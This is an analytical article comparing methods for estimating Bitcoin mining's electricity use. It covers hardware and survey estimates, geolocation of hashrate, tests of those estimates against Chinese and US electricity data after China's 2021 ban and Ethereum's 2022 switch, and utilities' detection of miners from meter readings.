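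The S7 and S9 estimates that Cambridge used for ten months and then dropped came from an early version of this method. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says the estimates broadly agreed with other studies at first, but the method then seemed to become less reliable. Part of the trouble may have been how Coin Metrics matched patterns to machines. Helmy and colleagues say their new method relies much less on anecdotal evidence, such as a new pattern appearing in the blocks around the time a new model went on sale. Matching by date could easily assign a pattern to the wrong machine.

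Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce*, published in June 2023, used data taken directly from real machines. It estimated that the network drew 13.4 GW in May 2023, 16% less than Cambridge's 15.9 GW. In a revision less than three months later, Cambridge lowered its estimate for 2023 up to mid-August by 7%. The same cut would bring the 15.9 GW down to 14.8 GW, still about 10% higher than Coin Metrics' figure. Cambridge adds 10% for cooling and other overheads, which would explain the rest of the gap if Coin Metrics counted only the machines.

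Nonce analysis can also show how long ASIC models stay in use. No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining* quotes Coin Metrics' finding that the S9, released in 2016, had only recently become too rare to detect. The newer S17 declined quickly because a design flaw made many units malfunction. Cambridge's age-based weights would give more weight to the S17 than to the S9 for as long as both were in the basket.

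But the nonces don't show how much power a machine draws. Analysts have to take this figure from specifications or tests, but owners can change the actual draw by installing different firmware, the software that controls the machine. In the 2025 Cambridge survey, manufacturers' own firmware accounted for only 44.4% of the hashrate of the 31 firms that answered the question.

### Counting what manufacturers sold

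Manufacturers' sales records offer another way to estimate the mix of machines. In *The Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin* (2019), Christian Stoll, Lena Klaaßen and Ulrich Gallersdörfer used documents that Bitmain, Canaan and Ebang had filed when they applied to list on the stock market. They estimated that Bitcoin mining was using a little under 50 TWh of electricity a year in late 2018.

Cambridge's first model, which assumed equal shares, produced very similar results. The agreement seemed to support both methods, but the 2023 revision showed that equal shares were not a safe assumption for later years.

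Sales figures don't show how many machines are still running, so analysts must also assume how long machines last. Neumueller found little agreement on that. Academic studies usually assumed a year and a half or less, while people in the industry said three to five years. The five invented machines used earlier can show how much this assumption matters, using the ages in Canaan's sales figures for 2017 to 2021. If machines last five years, the average is 19.8 J/TH and the example network draws 21.8 GW. If they last three, these fall to 18.0 J/TH and 19.8 GW.

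In 2022, almost all of Canaan's machines more than two years old would have lost money with electricity at five cents per kWh. Sales records can't show whether the owners had scrapped these machines, stored them or moved them somewhere with cheaper electricity.

The records have also become less representative. Stoll and his co-authors had filings from all three manufacturers, but Bitmain never completed its listing and doesn't publish accounts. Neumueller had to rely on Canaan's alone. In the Cambridge survey of mid-2024, Bitmain's machines supplied 82% of the hashrate and Canaan's 2.1%. The surveyed machines were mostly in North America, so Canaan may have a larger share elsewhere. Even so, Canaan's accounts now provide little direct evidence about the machines that do most of the mining.

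### Asking the miners

Researchers can also ask miners what machines they run. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 firms for its 2025 report. The firms' average efficiency ranged from 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH, with a median of 29.5. The centre used a figure of 28.2 J/TH to estimate total electricity use at 138.2 TWh a year for 30 June 2024. That figure is lower than the median because the centre weighted the firms by hashrate, and larger firms tended to have more efficient machines.

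The Cambridge index gave 137.4 TWh for the same date. The centre says this close agreement strengthens confidence in both estimates, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because two differences between the methods happened to cancel out. The index assumed that the average machine used 25.3 J/TH, 10% less than the surveyed firms reported, and then added 10% for overheads. The centre calculated the survey total from hardware efficiency and hashrate alone. Adding the same 10% for overheads would raise the survey total to 152 TWh, about 11% above the index's estimate.

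Earlier surveys by the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, suggest that the gap changes with mining profits. The index's energy per hash was 3% above the industry figure in June 2022 and 7% below it a year later. Cambridge expects a model based on profitability to vary in this way. June 2024 came just after the halving, when such a model would remove too many old machines.

The survey has weaknesses too. It provides little information about the 52% of the network that didn't take part. If those miners averaged 35 J/TH instead of 28.2, the total would be 155 TWh even without overheads. Some of them probably have older machines. The United States accounted for 75.4% of the activity in the survey, but another estimate that Cambridge cites puts its share of the network at 36%. Cambridge believes the survey underrepresents Russia, Africa and parts of Asia.

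The second survey, which produced the preliminary estimate of 190 TWh for December 2025, covered a little more than half of the network. According to The Energy Mag, Neumueller expected to publish the full report later in 2026. The 190 TWh estimate is 38% higher than the total for June 2024, but the sample also changed, with better coverage of countries such as Ethiopia. Some of the gap between the estimate and the index's latest reading of 151 TWh may come from the survey method.

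The U.S. Energy Information Administration has tried counting sites. Its estimate, published in February 2024, was based partly on a list of 137 mining facilities. The agency found the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts, or about 2.3% of average American electricity demand. If those sites ran at 80% of capacity, as the agency assumed, they would use about 72 TWh a year. The real figure could be higher, because the agency had no power figure for the other 36 sites and probably missed some altogether. It could also be lower, because some mines may not have filled their sites with machines.

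The agency had just begun a compulsory survey that could have replaced these assumptions with miners' own figures. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed in a settlement to destroy any answers it had already received. The lawsuit was about procedure, so it left open whether the agency could run such a survey after consulting the public.

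### Estimates for the same date

Many estimates appear to disagree only because they cover different periods. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists a study from August 2018 that put Bitcoin's electricity use at 105 TWh a year and one from November 2018 that put it at 30.1 TWh, but the two may not cover the same months. The next table compares estimates for the same or nearly the same date.

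| Date | Higher estimate (TWh a year) | Lower estimate (TWh a year) | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2018 | Income method: 40.2 | Bevand's machine model: 18.4 | Electricity takes 60% of income in the first and an implied 27% in the second |
| May 2023 | Cambridge index before revision: 139 | Nonce analysis: 117 | More old machines in the index, and possibly its 10% for overheads |
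| March and April 2024 | Cambridge index (March): 180 | Income method (April): 168 | Electricity takes an implied 39% of income in the first and 36% in the second |
| 30 June 2024 | Cambridge survey: 138.2 | Cambridge index: 137.4 | Almost none, because differences in energy per hash and overheads cancel |

Bevand estimated 14.2 to 27.5 TWh for January 2018, so even his upper bound was well below de Vries-Gao's figure. Bevand's evidence on machine prices favours the lower estimate, but neither of them had metered data for the network.

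The income method no longer gives consistently higher results. According to Bevand, Digiconomist's figures averaged 51% more than Cambridge's in 2018 but were about 7% lower by spring 2024. By then, De Vries-Gao had lowered the share of income he assumed miners spend on electricity, so the closer match doesn't show that his original 60% was right.

### Averages and failed forecasts

Two reviews have compared these methods more broadly. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, published one in 2019, and Cambridge refers readers to it for a detailed account of the errors in earlier studies. Cambridge's own examples are averaging over the wrong period and extrapolating too simply. The period matters because the network changes fast. The index rose from 137 TWh in June 2024 to 183 TWh that December, so an average for 2024 would have been well out of date by the end of the year.

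In 2021, Nuoa Lei, Eric Masanet and Koomey compared 22 studies and recommended a set of practices. Cambridge reports that they found its model the closest to those practices. But they were judging an early version, which Cambridge has since revised twice because it could overstate electricity use. Those errors were easier to find because Cambridge published its assumptions and recorded every change.

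Forecasts have done worse than estimates of current use. In January 2018, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted that Bitcoin would use 120 TWh of electricity a year by January 2019. De Vries-Gao published a chart rising toward the same figure. Bevand says that reaching it required a bitcoin price of $15,900. In mid-November 2018, Digiconomist's own index was still at 73 TWh. Bevand also found that Morgan Stanley's analysts had multiplied at one point where they should have divided, and that correcting this halved their forecast to 60 TWh.

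Extrapolating from hashrate also fails, because mining machines become more efficient. Between January 2021 and December 2024, the hashrate rose by 455%, but Cambridge's estimate of electricity use rose by only 111%. Someone who predicted the hashrate correctly but assumed constant efficiency would have expected about 480 TWh at the end of 2024, instead of Cambridge's estimate of 183 TWh.

Electricity per transaction is an even worse basis for a forecast, because miners use almost the same electricity whether a block is full or empty. Digiconomist divides the network's annual consumption by its transactions and gets about 1,018 kWh each. Multiplying that by the more than 700 billion digital payments the world makes each year gives nearly 28 times the world's electricity consumption, but De Vries-Gao himself estimates that the Bitcoin network can process at most about 220 million transactions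 a year. He also says that the bitcoin price is the main driver of the network's environmental impact.

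## Locating mining and checking estimates against metered electricity

Most countries publish figures for their electricity use, which analysts can use to check estimates of mining. If many miners in a known place stop at once, the figures should fall by about as much electricity as those miners were estimated to use. Large groups of miners have stopped suddenly in two well-studied cases, when China banned mining in 2021 and when Ethereum stopped using it in 2022. To test an estimate against China's statistics, an analyst first has to know how much of the network was in China.

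### Where the miners connect from

A mining machine connects to its pool's server over the internet, so the pool can see its IP address, the number that identifies the connection. Databases match most IP addresses to a country and often to a region. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses these locations to map the world's mining, but it never sees the addresses. Each participating pool adds up its members' hashrate by country, and sometimes by province, and sends the centre the totals. The centre combines them and applies each country's share to the whole network. If the pools' members compute 50 EH/s and 10 of those come from Kazakhstan, the centre assigns Kazakhstan 20% of the world's hashrate.

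The map runs from September 2019 to January 2022. Three or four pools supplied data at any one time, and together they had 32% to 38% of the network's hashrate. The map is accurate only if miners in other pools are distributed across countries in the same way as those in the sample. In April 2021 it showed China with 46% of the hashrate. If the sample covered 35% of the network, China's true share would have been 36% if it had 30% of the remaining hashrate, and 55% if it had 60%.

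The three original pools were all headquartered in China, though Cambridge argues that their low fees had also attracted many foreign members. China's share on the map fell from 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, but a change in the sample may explain part of the fall. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) notes that Foundry, a pool with mainly American members, had joined the sample in February.

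Miners can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or other proxy, which passes their traffic through another computer so that the pool sees that computer's address instead. One pool's data showed this so clearly in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that Cambridge divided Zhejiang's hashrate among the other Chinese provinces on the pool's list. Cambridge knows of no significant mining in Germany or Ireland, but its map for January 2022 still showed them with 3.06% and 1.97% of the world's mining, together more than Russia. Locations within China were also uncertain. Cambridge's map showed Xinjiang as the leading province, while CoinShares put Sichuan first, according to CoinDesk's *Cambridge University Releases New Tool for Tracking Global Bitcoin Mining Power*.

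Cambridge thinks the distortion is usually modest, because a distant proxy delays miners' messages, and a miner whose block arrives late can lose the reward to a competitor. But a miner who fears a police raid has good reason to accept that risk.

### China's two months at zero

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on mining. Over the next four weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Sichuan, which together had nearly 90% of Chinese mining, issued their own orders against it. Sichuan told its power companies to immediately stop supplying miners.

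The network's total hashrate fell by around 60%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, and its country figures imply about 149 EH/s in January 2021. Using the lowest of many noisy daily readings exaggerates the fall, but the fall still suggests that China's share before the ban was at least as high as the map's 46%. This evidence doesn't depend on IP addresses, because analysts calculate the total hashrate from the blocks.

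The map showed China at exactly zero in July and August, and journalists took this literally. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining there. The September data then showed China back at 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total.

At Cambridge's average energy per hash for 2021, machines with that hashrate would draw about 2 GW. Miners could hardly have found secret sites and power connections on that scale within a month. Cambridge thinks it more likely that many never left, but hid behind foreign proxies during the summer and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

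Cambridge's totals support this explanation. They imply that the network grew by 16 EH/s, from 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s, so the total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Miners are unlikely to have shipped that many machines into a country that had just banned mining. Some of the hashrate that the map assigned to other countries in August, including the 35% that put the United States in first place, was therefore probably in China.

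Cambridge's map ends with China at 21%, and Ibañez and colleagues assumed 15% for later months. The mining-services firm Luxor publishes a newer map that combines pool data with records of machine trading and firmware use, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Luxor estimated China's hashrate in late 2025 at 145 EH/s, or 14% of the network, according to Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), which also mentions rumours of police raids in Xinjiang. The estimate fell to 125 EH/s in early 2026, which Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) attributes to the shutdown of about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang in December. A drop of 20 EH/s works out to only 50 TH/s per machine, a quarter of an S21's hashrate, so either the machines were old or some soon restarted elsewhere. China's share was back up to 12% in the second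 quarter, according to ForkLog (2026).

If Luxor is right, China has more hashrate now than before the ban, but it needs less electricity because machines have become much more efficient. 125 EH/s would draw between 2.4 and 3.9 GW, assuming machines use between 17.5 J/TH (an S21) and 28.2 J/TH (the average in Cambridge's 2024 survey) and overheads add 10%.

Official figures from Russia offer a rough check on the newer map. Luxor gives Russia about 175 EH/s. Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* (2026) cites the Russian energy ministry's estimate that the country's mines have a capacity of 2.3 to 2.7 GW. Dividing that capacity by Luxor's hashrate gives 13 to 15 J/TH, which is more efficient than an S21, even before subtracting any power for cooling. Yet a Russian mining executive told the newspaper that miners there had tended to buy the best-value machines instead of the newest. Luxor may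 be overestimating Russia's share, or the ministry may be missing unregistered mines.

### China's electricity statistics after the ban

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, looked for the ban in electricity data. They had monthly consumption for all 31 of China's provinces from January 2018 to July 2023, and compared the four main mining provinces with the other 27. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, and in its simplest form it is a subtraction:

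effect of the ban = change in mining provinces − change in other provinces.

If consumption rose by 3% in the mining provinces and by 8% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national recession. This works only if consumption in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, and George and colleagues found no sign that it was diverging before the ban. They also adjusted for weather and gave each province its own seasonal pattern and long-term trend. They used Cambridge's map only to choose the four provinces, so an error in a province's share matters little.

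They estimate that the ban cut electricity consumption in each mining province by 5%, or 1,170 GWh a month. The total for the four provinces is 4,679 GWh a month, which is 0.59% of China's electricity use and about as much as Portugal consumes. Dividing by the 730 hours in a month gives an average of 6.4 GW.

This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 669 GWh. The 95% confidence interval for the four provinces together runs from a slight rise to a fall of nearly 14 GW. Weighting the comparison provinces to resemble the mining provinces before the ban gives a fall of 1,039 GWh per province, or 5.7 GW in total, with a somewhat smaller standard error.

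George and colleagues tested several other explanations. Stricter COVID-19 lockdowns in the mining provinces might have reduced consumption, but lockdowns were about equally strict elsewhere. Satellite measurements of night-time light showed no relative decline in economic activity. In June 2021 the central government also warned nine provinces, including Xinjiang and Yunnan, that they were missing their energy targets. Adjusting for all three factors changes the estimate only from 1,170 to 1,190 GWh. Fossil-fuel generation also fell, by 953 GWh a month per mining province, and the statistical evidence for that fall is stronger.

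The index's inputs can provide a figure for comparison. Taking the January 2021 network of 149 EH/s, China's 46% share from April, the index's energy per hash of nearly 70 J/TH and its PUE of 1.10,

149 × 10⁶ TH/s × 0.46 × 70 J/TH × 1.10 ≈ 5.3 GW.

The network grew before the ban, and its busiest days reached at least 194 EH/s, which would put Chinese mining at 6.9 GW. The four provinces had about 90% of Chinese mining, so their share comes to between 4.8 and 6.2 GW. The metered fall of 6.4 GW is slightly above that range.

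The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The electricity data cover the two years after the ban, when covert miners in China may still have been using around 2 GW, so the fall should have been smaller than the whole pre-ban load. But the ban also covered Ethereum and other currencies that the Bitcoin index leaves out, which should have made the fall larger. Because the statistical error is wide, the agreement between the figures rules out an index that was several times too high or too low, but can't confirm it to within, say, 30%.

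The results for individual provinces fit much less well. The next table compares them with the shares Asia Times reported from the first version of Cambridge's map.

| Province | Change in monthly consumption | Equivalent power | Place on the first map |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 GWh | −3.9 GW | Third, 8.07% |
| Yunnan | −1,738 GWh | −2.4 GW | Fourth, 5.42% |
| Xinjiang | −444 GWh | −0.6 GW | First |
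| Sichuan | +354 GWh (not significant) | +0.5 GW | Second, 9.66% |

The province with the largest share of mining on the map has one of the smallest changes in consumption, while Inner Mongolia accounts for more than half of the total fall. Even if Inner Mongolia had 8.07% of the world's hashrate in early 2021, its miners would have drawn only about 0.9 GW. Either the map badly understated mining there or something else also cut consumption by several gigawatts. The adjustment for energy targets wouldn't account for such a local cause, because Inner Mongolia wasn't among the nine provinces that received warnings. George and colleagues report small standard errors for the individual provinces, but the usual method understates the uncertainty when only one province is in the affected group.

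Sichuan is the other puzzle, because recorded electricity consumption there didn't fall after the ban. Miners used to move there for cheap hydropower in the rainy season, and on Cambridge's map Sichuan and Yunnan together had 63% of China's hashrate in summer. The ban came just as that season was starting. George and colleagues suggest that Sichuan's government enforced it leniently at first, which could explain a delayed fall but not two years without one. They also suggest that miners went underground and used small dams that aren't connected to the grid. That would explain the figures only if they included those dams' output or if the miners had been off the grid all along, because miners who moved from the grid to an uncounted dam would have lowered recorded consumption.

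Sichuan's accounts are also confusing because its electricity exports rose by 3,370 GWh a month, more than twice the rise in its generation. Unless imports also rose, Sichuan should have had less electricity left for itself. Two huge hydroelectric dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021, and the accounting for their output may have distorted the figures. The national total therefore matches the index better than its parts do, and some of the match may be luck.

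### How much of the load moved abroad

Many of the machines left China. George and colleagues found that after the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries grew by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics. The increase was worth about $34 million a month for the United States alone. There, the equipment went mostly to states that already had mines, such as Texas.

American electricity use seems to have risen as a result. George and colleagues compared five mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California) with the rest of the country and found that consumption grew by 416 GWh a month in each, or 2.8 GW across all five. Almost all of the increase was in industrial and commercial use, as one would expect from large mines.

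To measure the net effect, they put Chinese provinces and American states into a single model. Its results include a rise of 419 GWh in each American mining state and a figure of −1,692 GWh for each Chinese mining province. They treat the second figure as the fall in China, which would come to 9.3 GW over four provinces. That is far too much, because it is about four-fifths of the index's inputs for the entire Bitcoin network in early 2021, and China had only about half of the network.

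This is because the −1,692 GWh in the model's equation is the change in Chinese mining provinces relative to American mining states, so it includes the American rise of 419 GWh. Removing that rise leaves a fall of 1,692 − 419 = 1,273 GWh in each Chinese province, or 7.0 GW over the four, close to the 6.4 GW from the Chinese data alone.

The correction also raises the estimated share of mining that moved rather than stopped. George and colleagues calculate that the American increase offset 31% of the Chinese reduction. With the corrected reduction, the offset is 41%, and the net saving drops from 4,675 to about 3,000 GWh a month.

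Even the 41% figure leaves out some of the relocation, because George and colleagues had no monthly consumption data for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran. On Cambridge's map, Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's hashrate in August 2021. Ibañez and colleagues say that electricity consumption rose by 7.4% in the nine months after China's ban, as miners moved to Kazakhstan.

The American figure also has problems. California's consumption rose by 759 GWh a month, nearly as much as Texas's, although George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines in California. Moving California to the comparison group lowers the average rise to 313 GWh a month in the remaining four states. Georgia's consumption rose by only 172 GWh a month, although it had 31% of American hashrate at the end of 2021 according to the map. Even if every machine in Georgia had been as efficient as an S19, that much mining would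 have used about 520 GWh a month. Some of Georgia's mines were running before the ban, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the map overstated mining in the state.

Comparing whole countries works even less well. It puts the American increase at 8,034 GWh a month, or 11 GW, more than the entire Bitcoin network used on average in 2021. George and colleagues say that this estimate seems large and is not adjusted for weather.

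### Ethereum's switch

Ethereum's switch from mining to staking seems a better natural experiment than the Chinese ban. It happened at 2:45 a.m. US Eastern time on 15 September 2022. Ethereum's hashrate dropped to zero at once, and nobody could keep mining it in secret.

George and colleagues looked for a matching drop in hourly American electricity use with a method called regression discontinuity in time. They first estimated how consumption normally varies with the weather, hour, day of the week and month, and subtracted that. They then fitted one straight line to what remained before the switch and another to what remained after it. The gap between the lines at 2:45 is the estimated effect.

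Using 30 days on either side, they found that American consumption fell by 16.6 GW, or 3.2%. The estimate shrinks as the window widens, to 12.0 GW with 180 days and 6.8 GW with a full year. All three estimates are statistically significant.

They are also much too large. In *Ethereum Emissions*, McDonald (2022) estimated Ethereum's worldwide power use from its hashrate, much as Cambridge does for Bitcoin. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics cards (GPUs), and McDonald collected more than 500 measurements of their efficiency, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s) per watt. The typical figure rose from about 0.17 in 2015 to 0.48 in September 2022. He then allowed for power supplies, other components, cooling and grid losses, which together add about a third.

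His estimate peaks at 3.3 GW worldwide in May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6 GW. To check his choice of cards, he looked at the names miners in one pool had given their machines. About 8,000 names included a hardware model, and those machines averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt in late 2021. For 2018 he estimated 9.9 TWh, almost the same as an earlier study by Krause and Tolaymat but less than half of the 20.8 TWh that de Vries-Gao estimated with the income method.

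Just before the switch, Ethereum's hashrate was about 830 TH/s, or 830 million MH/s. At 0.48 MH/s per watt plus McDonald's overheads, the world's Ethereum miners would have drawn 2.3 GW. His least favourable assumptions raise that to about 3.5 GW, but even the smallest estimate of the American fall is nearly twice as large.

The same test works in reverse. If all of Ethereum's miners had been in the United States and drawn 6.8 GW, they would have computed 0.12 MH/s per watt. Taking out McDonald's overheads raises this to about 0.16, no better than the 0.15 to 0.18 that the two studies give for January 2016. At 16.6 GW, the cards would have been less than half as efficient as in January 2016. This comparison, which George and colleagues don't make, combines their results with McDonald's measurements. It shows that most of the drop they found must have had another cause.

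They would answer such doubts by pointing to where consumption fell. They located Ethereum's nodes, the computers that keep copies of its ledger, and counted them in each American state and in the area of each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply with demand on its part of the grid. Consumption fell most in the regions with the most nodes, which they say is hard to explain as coincidence. The table shows the average fall per region, with percentages calculated from their figures.

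| Rank by number of nodes | Fall per balancing authority | Fall per state |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 10 | 0.87 GW (2.9%) | 1.06 GW (3.9%) |
| 11 to 20 | 0.31 GW (3.0%) | 0.33 GW (3.1%) |
| 21 to 30 | 0.29 GW (3.6%) | 0.06 GW (0.7%) |
| 31 to 40 | 0.05 GW (3.5%) | 0.04 GW (1.5%) |
| All others | 0.09 GW (5.8%) | 0.08 GW (1.8%) |

Regions with more nodes also use more electricity, so a nationwide drop would be largest there in gigawatts. Among balancing authorities, the percentage fall is no larger at the top of the ranking than further down, which is what a nationwide cause such as cooler weather would produce. The state data support the argument better, since the top twenty states had larger percentage falls than the rest. But the top ten states' percentage fall was only slightly larger than that of the next ten, even though they had almost three times as many nodes per unit of electricity.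 Nodes are also a poor guide to where people mined, as George and colleagues acknowledge.

The season is a likely cause. In mid-September Americans are turning off their air conditioning, and fitting a straight line on each side of the switch can make a curved decline look like a sudden step. Without the adjustment for weather, the estimate rises from 16.6 to 24.0 GW. Leaving out the three days on either side of the switch raises it to 28.0 GW. If the miners had caused a single permanent drop, removing those days should have made little difference.

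Graphics cards can mine other currencies, so some of Ethereum's load remained after the switch. George and colleagues found that the hashrates of Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo jumped immediately afterwards, while Bitcoin's hardly changed, because graphics cards can't mine Bitcoin profitably. They estimate that about 30% of Ethereum's hashrate moved to five other currencies. Two of the five, Litecoin and Dogecoin, are unlikely destinations because specialised machines dominate their mining. Hashes of different currencies also take different amounts of work, so the safest comparison is with Ethereum Classic, whose algorithm is nearly the same. It gained 140 TH/s, or 17% of Ethereum's total.

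China's Bitcoin miners moved to another country and kept mining the same currency, because their ASICs were easy to ship but useless for most other work. George and colleagues expect AI companies to behave more like Ethereum's miners. AI companies' buildings are harder to move, but the companies can switch their graphics cards to other work or send the work to a data centre elsewhere.

### What national statistics can reveal

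The statistical errors give a rough idea of how large a load must be to be detected. In the Chinese study, a change in consumption across the four provinces had to reach about 7 GW to be clearly distinguishable from chance, or a little under 6 GW with the more precise method. Those provinces used about 127 GW on average, so the threshold is around 5% of their consumption. The ban changed consumption by about that much, so its effect is only just detectable.

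The American study's official margin of error is smaller, at 3 to 8 GW depending on the window, but its estimates vary by more than that with the choice of window and adjustments. The true drop was probably 1 or 2 GW in a country using about 500 GW, which is too small to separate reliably from the effects of weather with any choice of window.

Geographic concentration therefore matters as much as size. A 6 GW load is 5% of electricity demand in four Chinese provinces, but about 0.6% of demand nationwide. If China's miners had been spread evenly across all 31 provinces, the same analysis would have found nothing because there would have been no comparison group.

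The load also has to stop or start abruptly. These models give every province its own average consumption and trend, so a mine that runs throughout the period becomes part of the average, and mining that grows steadily over several years becomes part of the trend. Only a sudden change on a known date stands out, such as the drop after a ban or after an internet shutdown like the ones that cut off miners in Kazakhstan and Iran. The covert mining that has returned to China meets none of these conditions. Its estimated 2.4 to 3.9 GW would be 0.2% to 0.4% of the electricity the country used before the ban, and it built up over years.

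## Finding miners from metered consumption

A meter on a single building can reveal mining far too small to appear in national statistics. Miners are easiest to find this way when all their electricity passes through a working meter, because the utility already has a record of their consumption. Even where mining is banned, some miners have good reason to pay for their power, because a subsidised bill is small compared with what they earn from mining and tampering with the meter would be a second offence.

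### What mining looks like on a meter

Adding one S21 to a household that uses 4,000 kWh a year multiplies its electricity use by more than eight. Homes with air conditioning or electric heating can use several times as much as homes without, so what counts as high depends on the neighbourhood. A utility therefore has to compare each customer with similar premises nearby.

Mining also raises the load factor, though one machine in a house raises it less than one might expect. The next table assumes that the household's other use varies between 0.1 and 5 kW.

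| Premises | Average power | Lowest reading | Peak | Load factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Household | 0.46 kW | 0.1 kW | 5 kW | 0.09 |
| Household with one S21 | 3.96 kW | 3.6 kW | 8.5 kW | 0.47 |
| Household with ten S21s | 35.5 kW | 35.1 kW | 40 kW | 0.89 |

With a single machine, cooking and laundry still produce peaks, so the load factor stays well below 1. The lowest reading of the day is a better sign of a small miner, because the machine keeps running while everyone sleeps. With ten machines, the daily and weekly pattern almost disappears, and electricity use at four in the morning is only 12% below the evening peak.

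A new machine also causes a sudden rise in consumption. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) says that most ordinary people mining at home in Iran are beginners with one device, and that comparing their consumption with the same period a year earlier easily identifies them. The comparison fails if the miner has been running machines for more than a year, or has moved to a new address with them and has no earlier record there.

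It also fails for some businesses. Shakoor describes factories that shut down production lines less profitable than mining and run miners on holidays, which leaves their total consumption about the same. If the owner of the workshop described earlier closed it and ran one S21 there, only hourly readings would reveal the change.

### From readings to a ranked list

A utility can turn these signs into a list of suspects by calculating them for every customer, scoring each customer by how much they differ from similar customers, and sending inspectors to the highest-scoring customers first. The methods differ mainly in how they define normal use.

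One approach is to forecast how much electricity a household should use and look for customers who use far more. www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, describes a version from South Ural State University that accounts for altitude, family circumstances, appliances and weather. Its developer, Saidzhon Tavarov, says that miners there sign household contracts and then connect up to 200 kW, enough for 57 S21s. He reports 98% accuracy in nine cities, but this seems to be the accuracy of the forecasts for residential buildings, not the share of miners caught.

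Another method finds unusual daily patterns without forecasting. In *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) scale each customer's daily readings so that only the shape of the curve matters, then measure how much each pair of curves differs. A curve ranks as more suspicious if few others resemble it and it is far from any curve in a more crowded group. They combine this ranking with a second one, which is based on electricity missing from the area and is useful only against theft.

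They tested the method on Irish smart-meter data that they had altered to imitate tampering, so the results don't show how well it would find miners. Scaling the curves could even hide a miner, because it removes the level of consumption. An empty house with only a refrigerator running then has a nearly flat curve, much like a house full of mining machines, and a city may have thousands of empty houses. To find miners, the utility would have to add the level of consumption back into the score.

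A classifier can be trained to tell miners from other customers using data on customers whom inspectors have already visited. Amiri and Askari developed one with the power distribution company of Markazi Province, Iran, and described it in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (2022). According to Shakoor, the method first selects customers whose consumption has changed noticeably compared with similar times. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, then checks the time of day, voltage, power and power factor. The power factor is the power a load uses divided by the product of its voltage and current, which helps distinguish some kinds of equipment. Shakoor says the main problem is a high rate of false alarms, because water pumps and electric heaters produce similar readings.

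Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri (2025), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Unsupervised Machine Learning*, tested several methods on real mining loads from the same province, using 15-minute readings from 58 customers, 41 of them miners. They used power, power factor and features from dynamic mode decomposition, a technique that breaks a series of readings into a few patterns that each oscillate, grow or fade at a fixed rate. A steady load should consist mainly of a constant pattern.

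Simorgh and colleagues were most interested in methods that need no labelled examples, since confirmed cases are scarce and expensive to collect. These methods sort customers into two groups by similarity. The best one put 74% of the 58 customers in the correct group, while methods trained on labelled examples reached 85%. But 71% of the customers were miners, so the best unlabelled method classified only about two more customers correctly than calling everyone a miner would have.

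The sample is also too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for a utility. With only 17 honest customers, one false alarm is a rate of 6%, and even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

### Kuwait's 2025 crackdown

The best-known use of meter readings against miners came in Kuwait in April 2025, during a power shortage that had caused blackouts. Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* says the electricity ministry had identified around 100 homes used for mining in Al-Wafrah, in the far south. Some used up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity, and some reportedly used more than 100,000 kWh in March.

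A home that used 100,000 kWh over the 744 hours of March drew an average of 134 kW, enough to run 38 S21s, not counting cooling. If those homes were also the ones using 20 times the normal amount, an ordinary home in the area used about 5,000 kWh a month, more than the household in the table uses in a year. A threshold taken from a cooler country would then have flagged ordinary homes in Al-Wafrah too.

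These miners had little reason to steal electricity. *Kuwait cuts off crypto mining to save power* (Singh and Hamill-Stewart, 2025) reports that Kuwaiti citizens pay 0.7 US cents per kWh, a price unchanged since 1966. At that price 100,000 kWh costs $700, while 38 S21s would have earned nearly $13,000 in the month at the rate per hash for the end of 2024.

Arab Times reports that the interior ministry raided homes in the area on 24 April 2025, after obtaining legal authorisation. Singh and Hamill-Stewart cite local media reports that the ministry seized 50 homes, while Arab Times' *26 cryptocurrency miners detained in Kuwait's latest crackdown* gives 47 for the whole of Ahmadi Governorate, which includes Al-Wafrah. Arab Times' *Over 60 under investigation for illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that prosecutors were soon investigating about 60 people, some of them landlords. They confronted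 some suspects with unexplained deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 dinars a day, or roughly $10,000 to $13,000. Earning that much would have taken 900 to 1,200 S21s, so those suspects either mined in many houses or had other income.

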